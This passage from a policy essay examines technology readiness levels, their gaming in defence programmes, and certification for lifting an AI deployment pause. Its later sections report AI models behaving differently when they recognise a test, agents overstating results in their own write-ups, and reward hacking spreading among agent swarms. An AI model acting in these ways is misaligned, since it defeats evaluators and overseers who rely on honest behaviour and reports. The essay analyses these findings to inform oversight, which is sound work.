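Many of the experts GAO consulted think the scale already covers integration, since its upper levels require a demonstration inside a working system. That is a reasonable argument for a technology that goes through level 7, but Webb's technologies did not, because testing them in space would have meant launching something close to the telescope itself. The argument is also weaker for large systems. Some practitioners told GAO they were uneasy about judging a system with many parts and connections from ratings of a few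 technologies.

AI safeguards also depend on each other. Suppose a filter blocks harmful requests, a monitor flags suspicious activity that gets past it, and staff review the flags. Each has passed realistic tests. The developer then loosens the filter because customers complain about refusals, and flags rise from 50 a day to 5,000. The monitor still works as it did in its test, but the staff can no longer review every flag.

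### Integration levels and the system readiness level

In 2006 a group at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed rating the links between pairs of technologies as well. Its integration readiness level (IRL) runs from 1 to 9, like the technology scale. The group then combined the two sets of ratings into a system readiness level (SRL), a single number between 0 and 1.

The calculation starts by dividing every rating by 9. Each technology i then gets a score:

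Sᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ/9) × (TRLⱼ/9)

Here mᵢ is the number of technologies that i connects to, counting itself, and a technology's link with itself is always rated 9. The SRL is the average of these scores.

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, tested the formula on a small system. Technology A is at level 9, and B and C are at level 6. The link between A and B is at level 1, meaning hardly anyone has worked on it, and the link between B and C is at level 7. A and C are not connected. In a second version, A and C have a perfect link, at level 9.

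| | A and C not connected | A and C linked at level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for A | (1 + 0.074)/2 = 0.54 | (1 + 0.074 + 0.667)/3 = 0.58 |
| Score for B | (0.111 + 0.667 + 0.519)/3 = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Score for C | (0.519 + 0.667)/2 = 0.59 | (1 + 0.519 + 0.667)/3 = 0.73 |
| SRL | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The extra link raises the system's score, although the link between A and B is as bad as before. It also gives C a score of 0.73, higher than C's own technology rating of 6/9, or 0.67. The formula multiplies and averages ranks, so it has the same problem as with 9, 9 and 3, but the problem is harder to notice. Kujawski compares the formula to the credit ratings behind the 2008 financial crisis, when average scores for pools of mortgages hid the borrowers most likely to default.

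Kujawski would instead report the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level side by side, or count how many parts and links are at each level. For this system, the first method gives (6, 1), and the 1 shows that a link needs attention. Kujawski concedes that neither method predicts how much the next stage will cost or how long it will take.

In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), Kujawski complains that major defence programmes adopted the system readiness level (SRL) before anyone had properly checked its mathematics. Brian Sauser, who led work on the SRL, told Kujawski that there were counterarguments and that the measure had worked well for all his group's customers. Sauser offered to put him in touch with them, but Kujawski says he never received their details. GAO is more favourable and reports that several programmes have used a later version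 of the method successfully, though that version has a much shorter record than ordinary readiness assessments.

Engineers outside the dispute have been unenthusiastic. A team at John Deere tried the SRL on one project and told Olechowski and colleagues that the calculation "fell apart right away". A NASA technologist said that everybody wanted such a measure but nobody had produced a useful one.

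The integration ratings can be useful without the formula. An exit criterion could list each important link between safeguards, such as the one between the monitor and the staff who read its flags, and set a minimum level for each.

### How hard the next step is

A readiness level records what engineers have already done. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that a technology at level 6 may still need long and costly development, while another at level 2 may be easy to develop.

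Engineers have proposed separate measures of difficulty. Mankins's Research and Development Degree of Difficulty rates the remaining work from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The Advancement Degree of Difficulty is more detailed. Assessors answer questions about design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations, then estimate which tasks remain and their cost, duration and chance of failure. BP used a simpler version on a project with more than 500 components, marking each as low, medium or high difficulty alongside its readiness level.

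These measures give managers information they badly need, but they are forecasts. An assessor can use a test report to check whether a safeguard has reached level 6, but a claim that level 7 will be easy rests on judgement, and the people best placed to judge usually work on the project. Past progress helps a little. El-Khoury and Kenley found that using a technology's earlier pace to predict its later pace cut the typical forecasting error by 15%, though all their methods did worse in the final steps.

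A government could reasonably use difficulty ratings to decide which safeguards to fund during a pause and to prepare the public for a long one. But the ratings would be a poor criterion for ending the pause, because a prediction that a safeguard will soon work gives no protection until the safeguard works.

### When a rating lapses

A rating can fall when a technology's use changes, as ECSS warns, or when its design changes. Under NASA's guidance, a component at level 9 falls to level 5 when engineers put it into a different configuration. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* includes a similar rule that a new engine for a reusable rocket must start again at the appropriate level, however often the rocket has flown.

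It is less clear how changing one part affects the readiness level of the system around it. A NASA interviewee asked Olechowski and colleagues whether a whole vehicle at level 9 drops to a lower level when engineers replace one small piece. NASA's written guidance implies that it does, but not everyone at NASA accepts this.

Applied strictly, the rule would be hard on AI developers, who may change a model's instructions, tools or safety filters every week. A system that dropped to level 5 after every change would never get any higher. But a small change can matter a great deal, such as when a developer lets a model run programs when it could previously only answer questions. The practical answer is to list which changes cancel a rating and which need only a quick repeat of the old tests. The scale doesn't include such a list, so someone has to draw one up for each kind of system.

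### Whether assessors agree

Olechowski and colleagues gathered these complaints by interviewing people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and by reading company guidelines. They grouped the 15 difficulties they identified under system complexity, planning and the validity of the ratings. In a later journal version, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) reported 19 interviews. They chose the organisations for variety, so the study is good evidence that the problems exist but not of how common they are.

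Experienced users expect to disagree about readiness levels, and this is the most important finding for an exit criterion. An executive at BP doubted that three people working on the same project would give all the equipment the same levels. At Bombardier, reviewers interpreted the same definition differently, so one would want a particular test while another thought a simulation was enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale. Some of the disagreement comes from bias, since people tend to rate their favourite technology highly, but the Bombardier reviewers could all have been honest.

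Words such as "demonstrated" and "validated" don't specify how many tests a technology must pass, or what happens if it passes eight out of ten. A systems engineering manager at John Deere thought ratings used for real decisions needed criteria written for the type of product being rated. If so, an AI law that required only "level 7" would leave most of the threshold undefined, even if it named the version of the scale.

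Google's interviewees said that new consumer devices often appear within 12 months of the last model, but the technologies in them can take two or three years to develop. Frontier AI has the same mismatch. By the time a safeguard has passed its tests on one model, the developer may want to release a more capable one.

### Readiness scales for learning software

A machine learning system's good results in one set of conditions also may not carry over to similar ones. If a cable holds ten tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold nine, but a program that recognises tanks in sunshine and snow may still miss one in fog. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a military AI system could reach level 7 with a successful field demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

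In 2020 a group with experience of both spacecraft engineering and AI adapted the scale for machine learning. Its version runs from level 0, for basic research, to level 9, for a deployed system that its developers keep monitoring. A project must pass a review to move up a level, and it takes with it a written record of its data, tests and known weaknesses. A later version adds rules for returning a project to an earlier level, for example if reviewers find a flaw in the data. These rules suit software that keeps changing, and they help people keep track of why someone approved a system. They are mainly meant to help organisations build reliable products.

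In 2021, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed rating an AI technology separately for different degrees of generality. A driverless taxi that stays within one well-mapped district might be at level 9, while a car that could drive on any road in any weather would be much lower. People who disagree about whether "self-driving" has arrived are often talking about different degrees of generality. The same approach would prevent a developer from using a frontier model's long record as a writing assistant to claim that it is ready to manage a power station.

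Browne and Bailey go furthest beyond the original scale. They propose that a military AI system should have to pass five gates:

| Gate | What assessors would check |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The system pursues its commanders' goals and stays within legal and ethical limits |
| Justified confidence | Tests in varied and hostile conditions show that it works reliably enough for the mission |
| Governance | Somebody is accountable for it, monitors it and can shut it down |
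| Data readiness | Its training and test data cover the conditions it will meet |
| Human readiness | Its operators know how to use it and when to distrust it |

A drone trained only on summer pictures, for example, would get a low data rating for winter operations. The system has to pass all five gates, so excellent data can't compensate for untrained operators. This avoids the averaging problem, and the gates cover several things that a technology level doesn't measure.

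Browne and Bailey's framework still doesn't define the thresholds. It would hold back a system that made things up in 10% of its trials until its developers got the rate down to an "acceptable" level, which would depend on the mission. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could pass the alignment gate if extensive testing found no violation of certain constraints, but they don't say how much testing is enough. They would also let commanders deploy a system that only partly met one criterion if the need was urgent, as long as everyone knew about the shortfall. The framework covers only narrow systems that do specific tasks under human supervision, which leaves out the frontier models that a pause would cover.

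### Mature technology can still be dangerous

The alignment gate checks whether a weapon does what its commanders want within the limits they have accepted, which is not the test that the people it is aimed at would apply. Readiness scales have always measured a technology against its buyer's requirements, so they count harm to anyone else only if the buyer requires avoiding it.

Landmines are an extreme example. Armies have used them successfully for generations, so they would easily qualify for level 9. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines anyway, largely because they keep working for decades after a war and kill civilians who step on them. More testing would not have changed that decision, and making the mines more reliable would have made this harm worse.

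In the studies of delay and cost, the buyer bore most of the risk, which declined as the technology matured. With a model like Astra, most of the risk falls on people other than the buyer. If criminals used such a model to break into networks a thousand times, that record of operational use would meet the requirement for level 9.

If assessors rated the safeguards instead of the model, the ratings would still depend on what each safeguard was required to do. Suppose a filter is required to stop 95% of attempts to get instructions for making a biological weapon, and years of use show that it does. The filter qualifies for level 9, but somebody still has to decide whether letting the other 5% through is an acceptable risk to the public.

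## How readiness ratings have been gamed

Once the 95% requirement exists, the filter's developer has a reason to make the filter appear to meet it. Some developers will do this knowingly, while others will sincerely believe the filter is nearly ready and interpret every doubtful result in its favor. A second opinion can correct honest optimism, but deterring deliberate misrepresentation may require a penalty.

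Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and cut the pollution from diesel cars only during those tests, which was deliberate cheating. Readiness ratings seldom leave such clear evidence of intent. GAO blames overly optimistic assumptions about maturing technology for cost growth and delay in many programmes. If ratings usually fall when outsiders check them, the first assessors were biased, but they may not have known it. An admission or an internal document with a lower rating would show that they did.

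### The Army's Future Combat Systems

In May 2003 the US Army began developing Future Combat Systems, a plan to equip whole brigades with 18 new kinds of vehicle, aircraft, sensor and munition, joined by a wireless network. The vehicles would be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport aircraft, and their crews would survive by seeing and hitting the enemy first rather than by relying on heavy armour. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) put the cost of the first stage at $92 billion. The Army allowed five and a half years from the start of development to the production decision, less time than it had taken to develop a single major system.

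RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history the Army commissioned after the programme ended, reports that seven of the 31 critical technologies had reached level 6 at approval. GAO's later figure is ten of 52, probably because the Army had divided the list more finely by then. On either count, more than three-quarters were immature. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering concurred "with caution" and asked for plans to reduce the risk in the other 24. The under secretary for acquisition approved the programme on 17 May, set the Army 14 tasks and ordered a full review for November 2004, according to GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*.

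Army officials acknowledged that year that the programme had not been ready, but they thought early approval was necessary to create "irreversible momentum". Nextgov's *Army, GAO clash on FCS* (2004) reported that Army leaders also made an engineering argument that working on all the parts at once offered the best chance of synergy, while GAO wanted the Army to demonstrate the key technologies first. The officials who approved the programme in 2003 knew its ratings were low, so nobody needed to inflate them.

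The ratings then improved, as figures in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) show. The totals differ because the Army kept revising its list.

| Readiness level | Start, 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or above | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 or below | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |

The July 2007 ratings led to the programme's most damaging statistic, that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature after almost five years and $12 billion. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), that number depends on defining "mature" as level 7, which GAO recommends and Pentagon policy preferred. The policy also accepted level 6, which 32 of the 44 had reached, leaving 12 immature by that lower standard.

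The Army's cost estimate for Future Combat Systems rose from $92 billion to about $160 billion, and stayed there when the Army cut the 18 systems to 14. Outside estimates ran from $200 billion to $300 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the programme's vehicles in April 2009. Robinson (2009) reported in *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS* that a memorandum of 23 June ended the whole programme. By then the Army had spent about $18 billion on research and development. Lexington Institute's *Army's Canceled Future Combat System Wasn't A Total Waste Of Money* cites a total of $19.9 billion, including termination fees for Boeing, the main contractor.

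Gates wanted more confidence in the maturity of the technologies, but he also thought the vehicles' design did not reflect the lessons of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. When he cancelled the vehicles, the Army rated 40 of the 44 technologies at level 6 or above. Even if all the ratings were right, they measured whether the parts worked, and a light vehicle that relies on seeing the enemy first would still be poorly protected against bombs buried in the road.

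RAND's history mostly describes optimism that the contract rewarded. Boeing earned "performance" fees for completing events such as design reviews, and government staff had to judge whether an event was complete. Boeing also earned a fee if its own estimates of a brigade's future price stayed within agreed targets. RAND concludes that such estimates can be expected to always meet their targets, even when everyone works in good faith, because a complex estimate rests on so many adjustable assumptions. Boeing earned all the fees available to it before the 2009 restructuring.

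### The Ford-class carrier

The Navy's aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford shows what can go wrong after technologies receive high readiness ratings. Its new equipment includes electromagnetic catapults, arresting gear that stops aircraft on landing, and redesigned elevators that carry bombs and missiles to the flight deck. HRANA's *U.S. Navy Carrier Program Clears Hurdles* quotes GAO findings that the Navy produced several of the ship's new technologies before demonstrating that they were mature, in order to meet the dates for installing equipment in the hull.

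While the carrier Ford was still under construction, GAO's *Ford-Class Carriers* (2013) warned that poor reliability would limit what the ship could do at first. GAO expected the launch system, arresting gear, elevators and radar to fall well short of their required reliability when official testing began. According to HRANA's *Questions Persist For Carrier Ford As Navy Defends Design*, the Navy replied that GAO had overstated the effect of delays in land-based testing and that "the ship's design is stable".

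The ship joined the fleet in 2017. Nearly three years later, only five of its 11 weapons elevators worked, and its cost had reached $13.2 billion, 13News Now reported. At the time of GAO's review, none of the working elevators ran between the main deck and the lower decks, according to Task & Purpose, so the crew could not use them to bring munitions to the flight deck.

The Navy had all 11 elevators operating by December 2021. Janes reported that GAO then counted all 12 of the ship's critical technologies as mature, although the programme office conceded that "challenges persist in demonstrating their reliability". These can both be true because a readiness level shows that a technology has worked, but not how often it breaks. The Maritime Executive reported that the Pentagon's test office counted 109 failures in about 20,000 elevator trips. That is roughly one failure every 180 trips. If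 failures were independent and a crew needed 200 trips a day, only about a third of days would pass without a failure.

Shephard Media's *How the USS Gerald R Ford's new tech is proving the critics wrong* argued that the ship's 23 new technologies showed their value on its first operational deployment. The crew also reported flying enough missions in 2025 to meet commanders' requests, but those requests required a lower rate than the Navy had specified for the design.

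DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* gives the test office's latest assessment, covering fiscal year 2025. The launch system has gradually become more reliable, but the crew still depends on technical support from off the ship. The Navy has not scored any reliability data on the arresting gear for the official test since that test began in 2022. The elevators have not yet moved weapons at the rate the design requires. The Navy cancelled a four-day demonstration of sustained flying planned for June 2025, partly because the launch and landing equipment needed unplanned maintenance. Official testing should end in fiscal year 2027, ten years after delivery. The second ship is also due that year, two years later than the Navy had reported a year earlier, partly because of problems with the arresting gear and elevators.

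The evidence suggests schedule pressure more than deception. GAO and the Navy argued publicly about the same tests, and the Navy did not hide that it was building equipment early. The missing arresting-gear data is more worrying, because nobody can contradict an optimistic view of the gear without a failure count. However, DOT&E does not accuse the Navy of withholding data.

### Choosing what to rate

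A programme can raise its overall rating by leaving a difficult technology off its list of critical technologies. The Army left one off the list for the Crusader howitzer, apparently because it was familiar with the technology. For Future Combat Systems, the Army's list grew from 31 technologies to 55 and then shrank to 44. RAND gives several reasons for the removals, including cost, weight and loss of relevance. The removals don't look like cheating, because GAO found that some of the removed technologies were approaching full maturity, so removing them made the programme look worse.

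The changes still made it hard to compare one year's score with the next. In 2007 GAO asked the Pentagon to decide in advance which technologies it would score at a go/no-go review in 2009. The Pentagon agreed, but the criteria it issued in August 2008 did not identify the technologies, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO's follow-up report.

AI developers can game a ranking by leaving out models that score poorly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck spread their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would land, on average, about 20 points above its true level. The paper proposed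 limiting the number of private versions and banning the withdrawal of scores. A limit alone would only reduce the problem, since the highest-scoring of five such versions would still gain about 12 points. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis.

A developer can also rate one object and claim the result for another. The Army gave level 6 to a system for shooting down rockets fired at its vehicles, but based the rating on a design it did not go on to choose. The design it chose was at level 5. The Army also rated a new radio at level 6, although the radio's programme office said three of its component technologies were not mature enough. It gave level 7 to a guided shell that existing howitzers were firing, while engineers were still finding problems fitting the shell to the new cannon.

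Outside reviewers were the remedy, and they had some success. They lowered the rating of one munition's guidance system in 2007 and questioned three more ratings in 2008, including the radio's. But they did so four or five years after approval, and RAND found that reviewers sometimes lacked clear instructions about what evidence each level required.

Llama 4 is an example from AI. In April 2025, a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when the site ranked it, TechCrunch reported. The correction took only days because anyone could download the released model and test it. A certifier would need the same access to models that companies keep on their own computers.

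### Choosing an easy test

The Army's network shows how much a rating can depend on the test environment. Its test officials had connected 30 radios and other devices, while a brigade might need as many as 5,000. This kind of network slows down as it grows, and that increase would raise the number of possible pairs of devices from 435 to about 12.5 million. According to RAND, reviewers were due to assess nine critical technologies after a 30-device trial. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to judge whether the planned demonstrations were realistic enough. The first major one was not due until 2012, and the programme ended before then.

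A written description of the real mission worked better for the aircraft carrier Ford. While pilots were qualifying to land on the ship, the number of flights came close to the required rate, but the aircraft were not set up for the specified mission or flying at its pace. The description gave DOT&E grounds not to count those flights as meeting the requirement, although it couldn't make the Navy hold the proper demonstration.

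An AI test becomes easier if its questions have leaked into the training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models written descriptions of software bugs and asked which file contained each bug, without showing them the code. The models were right up to 76% of the time on problems from SWE-bench, a popular programming test, but at most 53% of the time on problems from software outside it. The gap suggests that the models partly remembered the answers. Comparing scores on old and new questions could help a certifier detect this, but new questions can leak too, so the certifier would have to keep writing more.

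Tests run in good faith can also be too narrow. In August 2025 METR graded an AI agent's programming with both automatic tests and human review. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of tasks, but reviewers found none of the passing code ready to use without changes. Human review caught problems the tests had missed, though it took much more work per task. Inviting the public to attack a safeguard can likewise reveal flaws that earlier testing did not, as it did with the system that hired testers had not fully defeated.

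### Counting a planned test as a passed one

In 2003 the Army expected all its critical technologies to reach level 6 by 2006. In 2006 it expected 80% to reach that level by 2007, and 73% did. Each time the Army revised its forecast, it still expected nearly all of them to be ready in time for the 2009 review. Its forecast for level 7 was bolder: six technologies would reach it by 2011, and all 44 by the production decision in 2013.

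These were presented as forecasts, but some of the claimed results were not much more certain. In January 2009, independent reviewers had yet to validate 13 of the Army's level 6 ratings. Counting those 13, 91% of the technologies had reached level 6 or above, compared with 61% without them.

Congress tried to close this gap with a law requiring the Pentagon to determine whether actual demonstrations, "rather than simulations", had shown that the concept would work. The Pentagon's review criteria instead required the Army to deliver certain prototypes and complete certain events. GAO noted that none of the criteria addressed whether the concept as a whole worked, so the Army could have met them all without showing that a brigade could see the enemy first.

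AI agents now write up their own experiments, so a write-up can overstate a result without any person intending it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. A certifier who read only the write-ups would have overrated both models. The remedy is to measure results independently, which is practical for one experiment but expensive for thousands.

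Using more agents to check the first ones may not help. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. These results suggest that a certifier should keep its checking agents from seeing the work of agents that have cheated, though this would not stop an agent that cheats on its own.

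### Lowering the requirement or going ahead anyway

Relaxing a requirement is often sensible, and the successful commercial managers in GAO's early research did it when a technology was late. But it games the rating when officials see the higher level and don't see that the task was made easier. For example, the Army first wanted its vehicles' protection system to stop both rocket-propelled grenades and long-range antitank missiles. It postponed the long-range demonstration to 2011 or 2012, tested the short-range part in late 2008, and declared that the system had reached level 6.

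The Ford's design included four arresting-gear engines, but the Navy dropped the requirement for the fourth to save money. The crew therefore has no backup way to rig the emergency barricade if an engine fails. The Navy now has money for an alternative, which it hopes to install in fiscal year 2029.

Two remedies proposed for Future Combat Systems depended on the cooperation of the people they were meant to restrain. In 2007 the Pentagon told each service to set up a board to review changes in requirements, but by March 2009 the Army had not set one up for the programme. GAO had also recommended that the go/no-go review require the maturity expected of a programme halfway through development, but it found that the Pentagon had instead set the level expected of a new programme.

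Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 resembles these cases because it replaced a promise to pause with a condition that was easier to satisfy. The company made the change openly, so the new promise could not be mistaken for the old one. But openness didn't prevent the change, and a company that can rewrite its own exit criterion could loosen it in the same way.

Officials may also proceed on a waiver, or something close to one, without changing the requirement or the rating, as they did with the Army's programme in 2003. The safeguard was the follow-up review in November 2004. In preparation, independent assessors reported finding no "show-stoppers", and the programme went on. Almost three years later, 12 technologies were still below level 6. GAO had pointed out in 2004 that the Army planned to start production even if some elements were not ready. The proposed US framework for frontier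 AI would make a similar exception by letting developers release a model if CAISI's evaluation overran its deadline.

### Research funding

Funders tempt applicants to overstate their readiness when they announce the level they want. If a call asks for work that starts at level 3, as the EU's call on paper-based electronics did, a team at level 2 can either not apply or describe its work as level 3.

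There is little evidence on how many teams inflate their ratings to match a call. Héder predicted abuse before the results were in, and although teams can inflate their levels because they declare them themselves, that doesn't show that they do. Even a large cluster of applications at exactly level 3 would prove little, since honest teams also look for calls that suit them. A funder could learn more by having outside assessors re-rate a random sample of projects without knowing what level the call had asked for. Expert reviewers already judge the proposals, but without a comparison like this, funders can't tell how much inflation the reviewers catch.

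### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen engineers programmed cars to behave differently under test, but an AI model may do so without anyone having planned it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's test results, Anthropic disclosed that in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor, the model said it thought it was being tested. It may have recognized tests more often than that, since a model can notice something without mentioning it.

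A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it recognises one, but the distortion can then be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but does something harmful in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will record harm in 1% of their trials (20% of 5%), while users will experience it 5% of the time. Running more trials of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

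Readiness scales offer no remedy for a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently, because technologies such as solar panels don't pose this problem. Anthropic concluded that it needed to make its tests more realistic. This should help, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting what remains artificial. Observing a model in real use avoids the problem, but a deployment pause rules out most real use. A certifier could still compare test results with records of the company's own staff using the model, and treat any large difference as a reason to distrust the tests.

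### Raising the bar to keep a pause in place

Opponents of lifting a pause could use most of the same methods in reverse. They could add a new safeguard to the critical list whenever the existing ones were about to pass, insist on a test environment harsher than any real one, or demand level 9, which no system can reach during a deployment pause. Some would have selfish reasons. A company with an approved model on the market gains from every month its rivals' models stay off it, and a government that is behind in AI gains time to catch up.

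In the Army's programme, this could easily happen without anyone falsifying a rating. From the same data, a critic who set the threshold for maturity at level 7 could report that 42 technologies were immature, while a supporter who set it at level 6 could report only 12. GAO published both figures and explained the difference, but campaigners would have little reason to do the same.

Raising the bar is sometimes right, as it was for SHA-1 once attackers could afford the computing power to break it. That change was based on new evidence about the threat, which anyone could check and which did not depend on who wanted the standard raised. If a safeguard reaches level 6 and someone demands level 7 that same week, with no new attack or failure to explain the change, the demand deserves the same suspicion as a developer's request to lower the requirement from 7 to 6.

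## Who certifies readiness, and who could do it for AI

Ending a pause involves three separate jobs: producing the evidence, certifying that it meets the exit criterion, and deciding whether to proceed. Certification means little if the certifier gains from the result. The people who built a technology are usually best placed to produce the evidence, but having built it also makes them poor certifiers. Institutions often combine the jobs anyway, to save money or because few people are qualified.

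### How the Pentagon divides the work

In American weapons buying, the programme manager produces most of the evidence from contractors' tests and usually picks the experts who assess it, as in GAO's five steps. Until 2011, the science and technology chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force, who stood outside the programme, directed these assessments. New Pentagon guidance that year gave responsibility for them to the programme manager, who had the most to lose from a low rating, and left the department's research office to review the result.

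A senior official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether full development can start, a step known as Milestone B. For most large programmes begun since late 2016, this official is the acquisition chief of the service that wants the weapon. Before then, it was usually an under secretary responsible for the whole department.

Since 2006, Congress has required this official to certify the technology. Section 2366b of title 10, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), barred any major programme from passing Milestone B until the official certified that its technology had worked in a relevant environment. In 2009, Congress added a requirement that the official rely on an independent review. *Milestone B Certifications and Determination*, a template for the memo that officials signed, puts the statement in the first person ("I certify that").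 The same official therefore did two of the three jobs, certifying the technology and approving the programme.

The same official could waive the requirement if the department would otherwise be "unable to meet critical national security objectives". An official who granted a waiver had to send Congress written reasons within 30 days and review the programme at least once a year until it met the requirements. Until then, every budget document about the programme had to state prominently that the programme had not fully met them. The official could not delegate either the certification or the waiver.

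In December 2024 Congress removed most of this. The section, now number 4252 in the U.S. Code, replaces "certification required" with "factors to be considered". The official confirms having considered 15 factors, including whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment. Congress also removed the waiver, the budget label, the ban on delegation and the reference to an independent review. An official could presumably find the evidence weak and approve the programme anyway, without a waiver. The official must still sign a written record and send it to Congress within 15 days, and can rescind the approval if the facts change.

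PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a copy of the law updated in April 2026, has the same wording. The wider reforms that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced in November 2025 also favoured speed. They put "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of groups of related programmes and gave them more freedom to trade performance for earlier delivery.

The older law is a better model for an AI pause. A government will sometimes want to lift a pause before developers have met the criterion, perhaps because a rival has not paused, and no statute can reliably prevent that. But a law can require a named official to state in writing that developers have not met the criterion, and can require the model to carry a warning until they do.

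### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the government, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Early in its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

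The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at each activation. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff who had dealt with the earlier version did not learn of the change.

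A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down.

An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers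 had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging.

Not everyone blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and had helped make American aviation very safe. Airlines had just had one of their safest decades, and the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. But certifiers need to know about findings like the 2012 test result, and the people who knew of it, whose careers depended on Boeing, did not pass it on.

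China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. Boeing repeatedly forecast a return to service by the end of the year. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, complained in December that the company was pursuing an unrealistic schedule, and Boeing dismissed its chief executive the same month. In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed conditions and invited comments. Its final order, on 18 November 2020, required airlines to:

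- install new software that compares both sensors and lets MCAS act only once per event
- install a working alert for when the sensors disagree
- move some wiring in the tail
- adopt revised instructions for pilots
- test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

FAA engineers and test pilots verified the design changes, and a board with members from NASA and the Air Force reviewed their work. Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators helped evaluate the training. Dickson, a former airline captain, flew the aircraft himself. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing a certificate for each new MAX. Two inspectors could easily agree on whether an airline had moved the wiring. Deciding whether the new software was safe enough still took judgement, but by then people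 outside Boeing were making that decision.

The European regulator reviewed the design itself rather than rely on the FAA's judgment. It lifted its ban ten weeks after the FAA did, with slightly different instructions for pilots. China approved the changes in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft in January 2023.

Congress still lets manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and bars their supervisors from interfering with their work. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The reviewers who ended the MAX's earlier grounding had examined its design, but this fault arose in manufacturing. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some new aircraft every other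 week.

### What AI companies have agreed to

AI companies have gone further than Boeing did, since they run most of their own safety tests and also judge the results. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should confirm that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

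The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow one day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies added deadlines in December. Each promised to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

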